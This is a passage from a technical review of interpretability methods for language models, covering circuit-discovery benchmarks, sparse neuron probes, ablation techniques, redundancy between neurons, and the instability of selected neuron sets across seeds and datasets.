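f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the preference for the right answer over the corrupted input's answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A perfect circuit has f = 1. They measure f at many circuit sizes and report the area between the curve and 1, so a smaller area is better. Their learned mask, uniform gradient sampling, applies to connections and estimates gradients differently from Cao and colleagues' probe.

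| Test | Learned mask | EAP-IG (inputs) | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Who received the object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The mask is competitive except on multiple choice. On the known circuit, another version of EAP-IG scored highest, at 0.81. Mueller and colleagues have no mask results for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B because the method needed too much memory. Not all masks have this limit, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that edge pruning has run on a model with 13 billion parameters.

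*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that combines the two approaches by starting an edge mask from EAP-IG scores instead of from scratch. A second measure, the area under the curve of f, is higher for circuits that improve performance. By this measure, the entry scored 2.37 for "who received the object" in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. On multiple choice in Qwen, both methods scored 1.16. Averaging the mask with three sets of attribution scores raised the entry's scores to 2.43 and 1.19.

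As of June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still describes EAP-IG as generally the strongest automated method on this benchmark. These rankings apply only loosely to subnetwork probes, because the benchmark covers only answers that the model already gives. The benchmark also works with whole attention heads and MLPs, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out, so a good score doesn't show that a mask can pick out the right neurons inside them.

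## Tests of whether the model uses what the probe selects

A probe selects neurons because they predict a label, but the model's output may not depend on them. The usual test, as in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is to remove the labeled property from the model's activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. The ablations of single neurons in Pythia and of circuits in GPT-2 were tests of this kind. Some had large effects and others had almost none. How to interpret these results depends on how the researchers changed the activations and whether other neurons carry the same information.

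### Four ways to change a neuron

Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 for plural nouns and about 3 for singular ones.

Zeroing sets a neuron's activation to 0. If the activation varies between 3 and 5 on real text, this removes the signal but also gives later layers a value outside that range. The output may change because those layers depend on the activation being near 4, even if the difference between 3 and 5 doesn't affect them.

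Mean replacement sets the activation to its average, 4, which removes only the variation. But no noun in this example has an activation of 4, and a later layer that treats any value above 3.5 as plural will treat 4 as plural. Replacing many neurons at once may also create a combination of values that no real text produces.

Patching replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input, such as the value of 3 it takes on a sentence with a singular noun. This value is realistic, but its combination with the unchanged neurons may not be. The neuron may also encode other differences between the two inputs, so it is best to copy from a sentence that differs only in whether the noun is singular or plural.

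Scaling multiplies the activation by a chosen factor. Researchers can then plot the output against the size of the change, but scaling can push the activation well outside the neuron's usual range, as when doubling turns 5 into 10. In that case, a large effect shows how much the neuron can change the output, which may be more than it normally does.

### When two neurons carry the same signal

All four methods can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses the information. Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and a later layer produces "are" whenever A + B is above 0.5. A sparse probe needs only one of them and selects A. Setting either neuron alone to zero lowers the sum for a plural subject from 2 to 1, so the model still produces "are". Setting both to zero lowers the sum to 0, and the model switches to "is".

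If the later layer read only B, zeroing A would also change nothing, this time because the model doesn't use A. The ablation can't distinguish the two cases.

One can at least train a new probe on what remains to check whether the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this for small four-layer models of several designs, which tracked whether a string had an odd or even number of ones (parity), the order of three objects after a series of swaps, or the nesting depth of brackets. After Jiang removed the direction that a linear probe read, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of 60 trained models.

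Removing this direction reduced accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop near zero shows whether a model needs the property. If removing random directions does little damage, a large drop does show that the model depends on that particular direction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the property were gone.

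To test that, Jiang removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. On the parity and ordering tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found this way eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and design, compared with at most 4% for random sets of the same size. The models therefore depended on information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was removed.

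In the tenth combination, parity in Mamba, the average loss was only 46%. Mamba is a design that reads text with a running state instead of attention. In one of its four training runs on parity, linear probes failed after 23 removals, but the model solved the task as well as before. The model may have stored parity in a non-linear form, which this method doesn't remove.

Larger models are harder to test. Jiang fine-tuned the 160-million-parameter Pythia on parity and removed up to 256 of 768 directions. This eliminated 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for random directions. But in the experiments on pretrained models, only 4 of 16 cases reached chance before the removal limit, so complete removal might have reduced accuracy further.

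### A good probe with a bad ranking

Researchers usually evaluate sparse neuron probes by the accuracy of a probe that reads the top-ranked neurons, but redundancy complicates this evaluation. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identify two problems with using accuracy this way. First, a good probe can score well even with badly chosen neurons, so its accuracy doesn't separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking. Second, accuracy shows only what the neurons encode, which may differ from what the model uses.

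They compared three rankings of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output:

- Linear ranks neurons by the average size of their weights in a linear classifier, a slightly modified version of the method of Dalvi and colleagues.
- Gaussian is the method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a Gaussian probe.
- Probeless, their own method, trains no classifier. It ranks neurons by how far their averages differ between values of the property.

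If q(z) is the average vector of all words with value z, such as past tense, the Probeless scores are

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over pairs of values

With two values, this is the difference of class means.

To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, they tested the linear and Gaussian probes with all three rankings, their reverses, and a random ranking. They ran these 14 combinations on multilingual BERT for 13 grammatical properties in nine languages, at layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every language has every property, which left 156 cases.

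In almost half of the cases, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In the rest, the Gaussian probe fitted the data so poorly that the linear probe beat it even when using random or reversed rankings.

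Selectivity helps explain the Gaussian probe's wins. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear probe with every ranking, so it memorised more. With bad rankings, it won most of the part-of-speech cases. Many words in these cases are function words such as pronouns and determiners, whose tags are easy to memorise.

Using the same probe for every ranking makes the comparison fairer. The linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but more accurate with its own when it used many. It was usually less accurate with the Probeless ranking than with either. Judged by accuracy alone, the Gaussian ranking would be the one to use for a short list of neurons.

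### Changing tense, number and gender

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked neurons and ran the rest of the model. They did this for English, Spanish and French, where software could analyse the words the model produced. The model received the original words as input, so it should mostly reproduce them when no neurons are changed.

Zeroing neurons was almost useless. Zeroing up to about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually didn't affect the output. Zeroing more made the model produce common words such as "and", and eventually meaningless punctuation. Reversed neuron rankings sometimes did better than the original ones.

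Their second intervention shifts each selected neuron from the average for the word's current value z towards the average for another value z′:

hⱼ → hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z))

The multiplier α is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest. A change counts as successful only if the model keeps the same lemma but changes the target property. When the target is tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not.

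For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of the words, and 37% of all words changed in the intended way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the words and none as intended. The table shows intended changes at the last layer, measured where adding more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
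|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish tense | 31% (130) | 18% (70) | 33% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

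Across the three layers, Probeless had the highest rate in 19 of 24 cases. The Gaussian ranking, which had looked best for short lists, usually came last. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear and Probeless were about equal and Gaussian again did worse.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that Probeless is better at finding neurons the model uses. Their results support the first conclusion well, since the model's output depended on some informative neurons much more than on others. The second is less certain because the intervention favours Probeless. For a property with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the same differences that the shift multiplies, so the neurons with the largest differences also get the largest multipliers.

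Redundancy may also put the Gaussian ranking at a disadvantage in interventions. When two neurons carry the same signal, the second adds little to a probe that already includes the first, so it ranks low. Leaving out duplicates helps a small probe, but an intervention on the top-ranked neurons then changes only one copy of the signal. Probeless would rank both neurons highly, so the intervention would change both.

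The shifts are also large. A multiplier of 8 shifts a neuron's activation by eight times the average difference between, say, past and present tense. The results show that these neurons can control the tense of the output, but a smaller, more natural change might have little effect.

### Pruning the model before probing it

Another way to test whether language models need grammatical information is to prune a model for the task it was trained on and then probe what is left. If the model encodes parts of speech only because it has spare capacity, the probe's score should fall when pruning removes that capacity. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a small version of RoBERTa and with CoVe, an LSTM trained to translate English into German.

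The researchers trained each model, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. Unlike in a subnetwork probe, grammatical labels did not influence the choice of weights. The researchers could remove up to 60% of the weights without much harm to the models' performance on their own tasks. Probes for parts of speech, names, phrases and sentence structure generally became less accurate as the model's own loss rose. Part-of-speech scores fell slowly and phrase scores more steeply.

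The probes still worked on models that had lost many weights, so spare capacity alone doesn't explain their accuracy. But the correlation doesn't show that predicting words requires grammar, because heavy pruning damages a model in many ways at once. The correlation disappeared among the better CoVe models. CoVe's scores for parts of speech and names hardly fell, probably because its input word vectors, which were not pruned, were enough for these tasks on their own.

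The probe also compensated for some of the damage from pruning. Up to about 40% pruning, accuracy stayed nearly constant for words common in the probe's training data but fell for rare ones. Nikoulina and colleagues suggest that the probe can recover the tags of the common words.

### Removing the property from a trained model

Nikoulina and colleagues also used repeated linear removals like Jiang's to erase properties from the last layer of BERT. They retrained only the output layer, and the loss rose by 0.13 for types of names, 0.54 for 17 broad part-of-speech tags, and 0.70 and 0.87 for two more detailed sets of tags.

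They explain this order by how much of the text's information the labels carry:

ρ = H(T) / H(W)

Here W is the text and T is the sequence of labels. In the same order as the losses, the four values are 0.18, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.42. The paper also proves that when ρ is large enough, removing all information about T must make word prediction worse.

The theorem is limited evidence about grammar because it holds for any labels that the text determines, including the random tags of a control task. Those tags are at least as hard to predict from their neighbours as real ones, so their ρ would probably be no smaller. The proof also requires ρ to be greater than 1 − σ, where σ is the share of the sentence's information that a vector carries about one word. With ρ at 0.42, one word would have to account for over 58% of the sentence's information, which seems possible only in very short sentences.

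The measured losses don't depend on the theorem, but their table includes no random removals of the same size. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show why this matters. They compared repeated removal with mean projection, which removes just one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all the others. BERT originally predicted 94.1% of words correctly, with the words visible in the input. The table shows its accuracy afterwards:

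| Property | Repeated removal | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, repeated removal needed 779 and 765 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Removing that many random directions deletes nearly everything, so the comparison provides little evidence about grammar. Mean projection removed 41 and 45 directions, and random removals of that size did almost no harm. A third method, LEACE, gave the same pattern with smaller drops. These results are good evidence that BERT's output layer uses directions related to parts of speech, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested here whether BERT could reproduce visible words, which is easier than filling in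 hidden ones.

Removing whole attention heads is a cruder test. Li and colleagues searched GPT-2 for the heads that matter most to a property, training the mask and the prompt together. They then removed those heads and measured how well the model still predicted text. This tests the probe's selection on the model's own task and allows comparisons between properties. However, a head can have several functions. If many properties depend on a head that copies information from the previous word, removing it will harm language modelling whether or not the model needs the property being probed. A rise in loss therefore shows only that the model needs the removed heads. Any conclusion about the property also requires comparisons with removing heads chosen at random or for other properties.

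Heads can also be chosen by their Shapley values, which take redundancy into account. A head's Shapley value is its average contribution when it joins different sets of other heads. In the example with neurons A and B, adding A helps if B is off and does nothing if B is on, so each neuron gets half the credit. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) applies this method to grammar in BERT and RoBERTa, and reports that switching off the selected heads often severely harmed the models' grammaticality judgements.

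### Neurons that distinguish AI-written text

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) found a strong contrast between patching and mean replacement. They trained sparse probes to distinguish human-written text from the output of six language models, with 7,500 texts for each. The probes used BERT's vectors for the marker at the start of each text from all twelve layers, a total of 9,216 coordinates. An L1 penalty selected between 53 and 92 of these in each run. A separate dense probe on all the coordinates was 90.5% to 98.8% accurate.

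They then replaced the selected neurons' activations on a human-written text with those from a random AI-written text of the same kind, such as another news article or review. This changed the dense probe's answer to "AI" in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as patching random neurons did. Patching activations from human-written texts into AI-written ones changed 0.7% to 5.7% of answers. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their means lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six language models, and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

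Blicharz and Grunwald attribute the small drops to redundancy, since thousands of other coordinates also carry the signal and the dense probe uses them all. This fits with how an L1 penalty tends to keep only one of several duplicates. Patching has a larger effect because it inserts evidence for the wrong answer, while replacing activations with the mean only removes evidence for the right one.

Their interventions show which inputs the dense probe depends on, but not whether BERT uses these neurons. They edited stored activations and gave them to the probe without running them through the rest of BERT. BERT has no output for whether a text is AI-written, so testing whether it uses the neurons would require measuring something it does produce, such as its predictions of hidden words.

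### Choosing neurons by their effect

Researchers can avoid the gap between encoded and used information by selecting neurons for their effect on the output from the start. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For sentence pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", it scores each MLP neuron by

(difference in activation between the two sentences) × (estimated effect of the neuron on the answer)

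The answer is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, such as "are" over "is". The second factor comes from a gradient through a simplified copy of the model, in which linear approximations replace the non-linear steps.

The tests run the original model and replace some neurons' activations with their means. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that the selected neurons recover by themselves, and it should be 1, as in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Completeness is the share that remains when only the selected neurons lose their real activations, and it should be 0. About 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each word position) nearly met both conditions on new sentences of the same four types.

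Testing completeness reveals redundancy that a sparse probe misses. In the example with A and B, keeping only A is enough to produce "are", so A alone passes the first test. But if A is zeroed, B still produces the same answer, so A alone fails the second test, and only A and B together pass both.

The same study used scaling on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the researchers found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with clear descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

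Changing one neuron in layer 23, whose description relates to state capitals, had a similar effect across 50 questions. Multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is strong evidence that the model's answer depends on that neuron, because the range includes moderate changes and the new answer fits the neuron's apparent role. The evidence from the six groups is weaker because the researchers chose a factor for each group from a range of −4 to 4, and negative factors reverse the sign of an activation.

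## Whether the selected neurons are stable and unique

Even if changing the selected neurons changes the model's answer, another search might have found different neurons with the same effect. Before calling a few neurons "the plural neurons" of a model, a researcher should check whether the search selects them again with a new random seed, a new sample of text or a different penalty. They should also check whether another set would work as well, because a stable result need not be unique. For example, a program that always keeps the lower-numbered of two duplicate neurons returns the same list every time, although the other neuron would work equally well.

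### Why L1 drops one of two similar neurons

When two neurons carry the same signal, a very small difference between them can decide which one an L1 penalty keeps. Suppose neurons A and B are both at 0 for singular nouns. For plural nouns, A is at 1, while B is at 1.05 in one training sample and at 0.95 in another. If the classifier needs a weighted sum of 1 for plural nouns, the weights in the sample with 1.05 must satisfy

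w_A + 1.05 w_B = 1

Using only A costs a penalty of 1, using only B costs 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and any mixture costs something in between. L1 therefore puts all the weight on B. In the other sample, B alone would cost 1.05, so all the weight goes to A. The table compares this with a squared penalty and with an elastic net that adds the two penalties in equal parts:

| Penalty | Weights of A and B, with B at 1.05 | Weights of A and B, with B at 0.95 |
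|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 and 0.95 | 1 and 0 |
| Squared | 0.48 and 0.50 | 0.53 and 0.50 |
| Elastic net | 0.46 and 0.51 | 0.54 and 0.49 |

A small change in B reverses the L1 selection but barely affects the other weights. If A and B were identical, every way of dividing the weight between them would have the same L1 penalty, so the split would depend on details of the software.

Elastic net makes the list of selected neurons more repeatable by keeping neurons that carry the same signal, but it can mislead a researcher who ranks neurons by weight. If ten neurons carry the same signal, each gets about a tenth of the weight, so all ten may rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies.

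### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used an L1 penalty to look for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked six language models trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 examples that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. At each token, they gave every MLP neuron a contribution score:

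cⱼ = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here zⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ holds its output weights, h is the MLP's whole output, and the bars denote the length of a vector. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 6, its score is 0.05. A highly active neuron with tiny output weights gets a low score. The score measures only the relative size of the vector a neuron adds, which may have no effect on the answer, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of causal efficacy.

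They averaged the scores over the words of the answer and, separately, over the remaining words. The classifier was trained to distinguish the answer words of false answers from everything else, and they call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's trivia accuracy with those neurons suppressed. The number of H-neurons therefore depends partly on how much suppressing them harms the model.

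The table shows the accuracy of classifiers on H-neurons and on the same number of random neurons. The invented questions are about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | Share selected | Trivia: H-neurons | Trivia: random | Invented: H-neurons | Invented: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
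| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B each have about 459,000 MLP neurons, so the classifier uses roughly 160 neurons in Mistral-7B and 9 in Llama 3.1 8B. The H-neurons do better than random ones in every case except invented questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where they do worse than guessing.

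Gao and colleagues also scaled the activations of these neurons. Amplifying them generally made the models more compliant, for example with false premises or misleading information, and suppressing them made the models less compliant. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

The random baseline shows that the H-neurons are more informative than typical neurons. It doesn't show that they are the only informative ones, because a random draw of nine neurons from 459,000 will almost certainly miss any good alternatives. A stricter test would exclude the H-neurons and search again.

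### Repeating the search

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The question sets were TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web users). The searches selected between two and ten of 348,160 neurons.

The neurons again predicted hallucinations. In Gemma, the AUC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that their improvements over the baseline exceed the original ones on the first two datasets, but the improvements aren't comparable because the baselines differ. Cavus and colleagues subtracted 0.5, the AUC of guessing, whereas the original study subtracted the accuracy obtained with random neurons.

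They then applied five diagnostics, each with a result that would count against the claim that the behaviour is localised in these neurons:

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | Above 0.7 for more than 30% of selected neurons | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Overlap between searches on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Agreement between L1 and squared-penalty rankings | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
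| Effect of suppression | No more than for random neurons | 2.4 points, against 1.4 |
| Overlap between datasets | Near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

The correlations fit the two-neuron example, since most selected neurons have a partner that L1 might have selected instead. But a partner at the threshold correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the selected neuron's variance (0.7² = 0.49), so it is far from a copy. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the partners could replace the selected neurons. They also don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner among the other 348,000, so the selected neurons may not be unusual in having one.

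Their measure of overlap between two sets, the Jaccard similarity, is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set. It gives lower values than one might expect. Two sets of ten with six neurons in common have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. The overlap of 0.47 on TriviaQA therefore means that two searches agree on roughly six neurons out of ten.

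The threshold of 0.7 is also very strict for short lists. On NQ-Open, where four neurons are selected, two sets that differ in a single neuron score 0.6, so only identical sets pass. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are rules of thumb.

L1 and squared-penalty rankings are expected to disagree when many neurons are correlated, so their disagreement here doesn't show that the L1 selection is uninformative.

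The evidence from interventions is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. On TriviaQA, suppressing nine selected neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, more than half as large a drop. The significance test (p < 0.001) compares suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points, to 0.504.

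The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should make the answers more accurate. Instead, accuracy fell in both models, and it also fell when the researchers doubled the activations. This may be because they counted refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model would score lower. Another possible reason is that they selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that predict true answers, while Gao and colleagues used only those with positive weights.

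### Different datasets, different neurons

In Gemma, the neuron sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, where chance would give almost none. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. A fair comparison for the overlap of 0.29 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is the 0.47 and 0.69 that Cavus and colleagues got by resampling the same dataset. Any study that compares neuron sets across languages or tasks needs this kind of reference value, because the search would not select exactly the same neurons even if the task stayed the same.

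The BioASQ and NQ-Open results are evidence that the selected neurons are not unique. The classifier trained on NQ-Open uses none of the neurons selected for BioASQ, yet it separates true from false BioASQ answers with an AUC of 0.809. The classifier trained on BioASQ reaches 0.969, so its neurons work better, but they aren't the only ones that carry the signal.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran a larger test on five models and six kinds of task. The overlap between neuron sets from different random seeds averaged 0.467 across all their experiments, almost the same as the audit's figure for TriviaQA. They take this as reassurance that the neurons reflect a real signal, whereas Cavus and colleagues take similar numbers as a warning. Both readings are reasonable. Two random sets of 100 neurons from a model with over 300,000 would share almost none, so the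 data do constrain the selection, but an overlap of 0.467 means that over a third of each set changes between runs.

When classifiers were tested on a new task, the average AUC in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments fell from 0.783 to 0.563, and they conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, their tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where an error is a wrong classification rather than an invented fact. If a model answers "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another, a neuron that tracks the answer "yes" would predict errors on the first and correct answers on the second. This might explain why some classifiers did much worse than guessing on a new task, with an AUC as low as 0.210.

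Scaling the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 changed the error rate by less than one percentage point in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because they measured compliance and calculated the contribution score differently.

### Masks from different random seeds

Cao and colleagues published one run per setting of their subnetwork probe and did not report how much its masks vary. Related kinds of mask vary a lot. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports results from fine-tuning BERT with five random seeds and then pruning its attention heads. Agreement on which heads survived was between 0.15 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had low importance scores, so the search could have removed almost any of them with equal success. The seeds also affected the fine-tuned weights,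 which a subnetwork probe would keep frozen.

Masks over single weights seem to overlap even less. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) uses masks to find the weights in GPT-2 small that are critical to particular groups of facts, and compares the results from three random seeds. Only about 3.7% of the weights found with at least one seed were found with all three.

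Two subnetworks with the same score may also behave differently on other data. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) examines a BERT model fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another. Pruning half of the model with 12 different random seeds gave subnetworks whose accuracy was within 3% of the full model's on ordinary test sentences but varied widely on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. Some did well when the two sentences shared most of their words, as in "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "the judge thanked the lawyer", while others did well on other kinds of shortcut-exposing sentences.

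### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that perform the same task. They trained masks over the roughly 32,500 connections between components of GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier solution. On the "who received the object" task, two masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With either mask, GPT-2 got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. The two masks shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, but random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

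Without the added penalty, 20 runs from random starting points shared only 20 (0.3%) of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one run. This is a strict measure of overlap, because a connection missing from even one run is excluded. The runs averaged 987 connections each, so each of the 6,560 appeared in about three runs on average. Random sets of the same size would have covered about 15,000 connections in total. The selected connections therefore varied a great deal between runs, but some were still more likely to be selected than others.

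Chen and colleagues intersected their circuits and found three shared connections, which form a path from the input through the MLP in the lowest layer and one attention head to the output. This path alone got 86.7% of answers right. When they prohibited all three connections, the search failed to find a good circuit for the whole task. But it succeeded when they searched separately for each of the task's two sentence patterns, which differ in the order of the names. Whether a component seems essential can therefore depend on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

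The overlap between runs also depends on what the mask is trained to reproduce. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064 when the mask was trained only to give the right answer, and 0.340 when it had to match all of the model's predictions. Subnetwork probes resemble the less stable case because they train the mask on labels alone, but the comparison is inexact because they also train a head.

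The same pattern appears in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every subnetwork and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. On average, each was consistent with over 500 different assignments of logic gates to its neurons. Larger networks had more such explanations. The number fell as networks learned more logic functions at once, up to about four functions. Keeping only the smallest circuits did not reliably leave just one.

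### Alternatives within a single list

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how many neurons in a selected group are necessary. Yavuz gave small language models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

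Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer had one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data. These are pilot results, with at most 11 questions per model.

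An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that setting a group of neurons to zero can affect a model more than setting random neurons to zero, even if the group does not carry the information in question. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so the model needed them to answer but did not seem to store the particular city there.

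### What "these neurons encode X" can mean

For some purposes, it doesn't matter that other neurons would work equally well. A hallucination detector only has to work on new data, so any accurate set of neurons will do. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that a non-unique explanation can be good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Control is more demanding than prediction, though, because suppressing one set of neurons may have little effect if another set carries the same signal.

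When several sets of neurons work equally well, "these neurons encode X" can mean only that a specified kind of probe can recover X from them, and other neurons may encode X too. A claim about how the model works is safer if it covers the whole group of correlated neurons and gives the share of repeated searches that selected each one.

A researcher could test the stronger claim that these are *the* neurons for X by excluding them and their close correlates, searching again, and comparing the scores. Suppose a probe on the original ten neurons reaches 90%. If ten replacements reach 89%, the original ten are only a sample of the neurons that encode X. If the best replacements reach only 65%, X is concentrated in the excluded neurons, although the original ten may still be interchangeable with their correlates.
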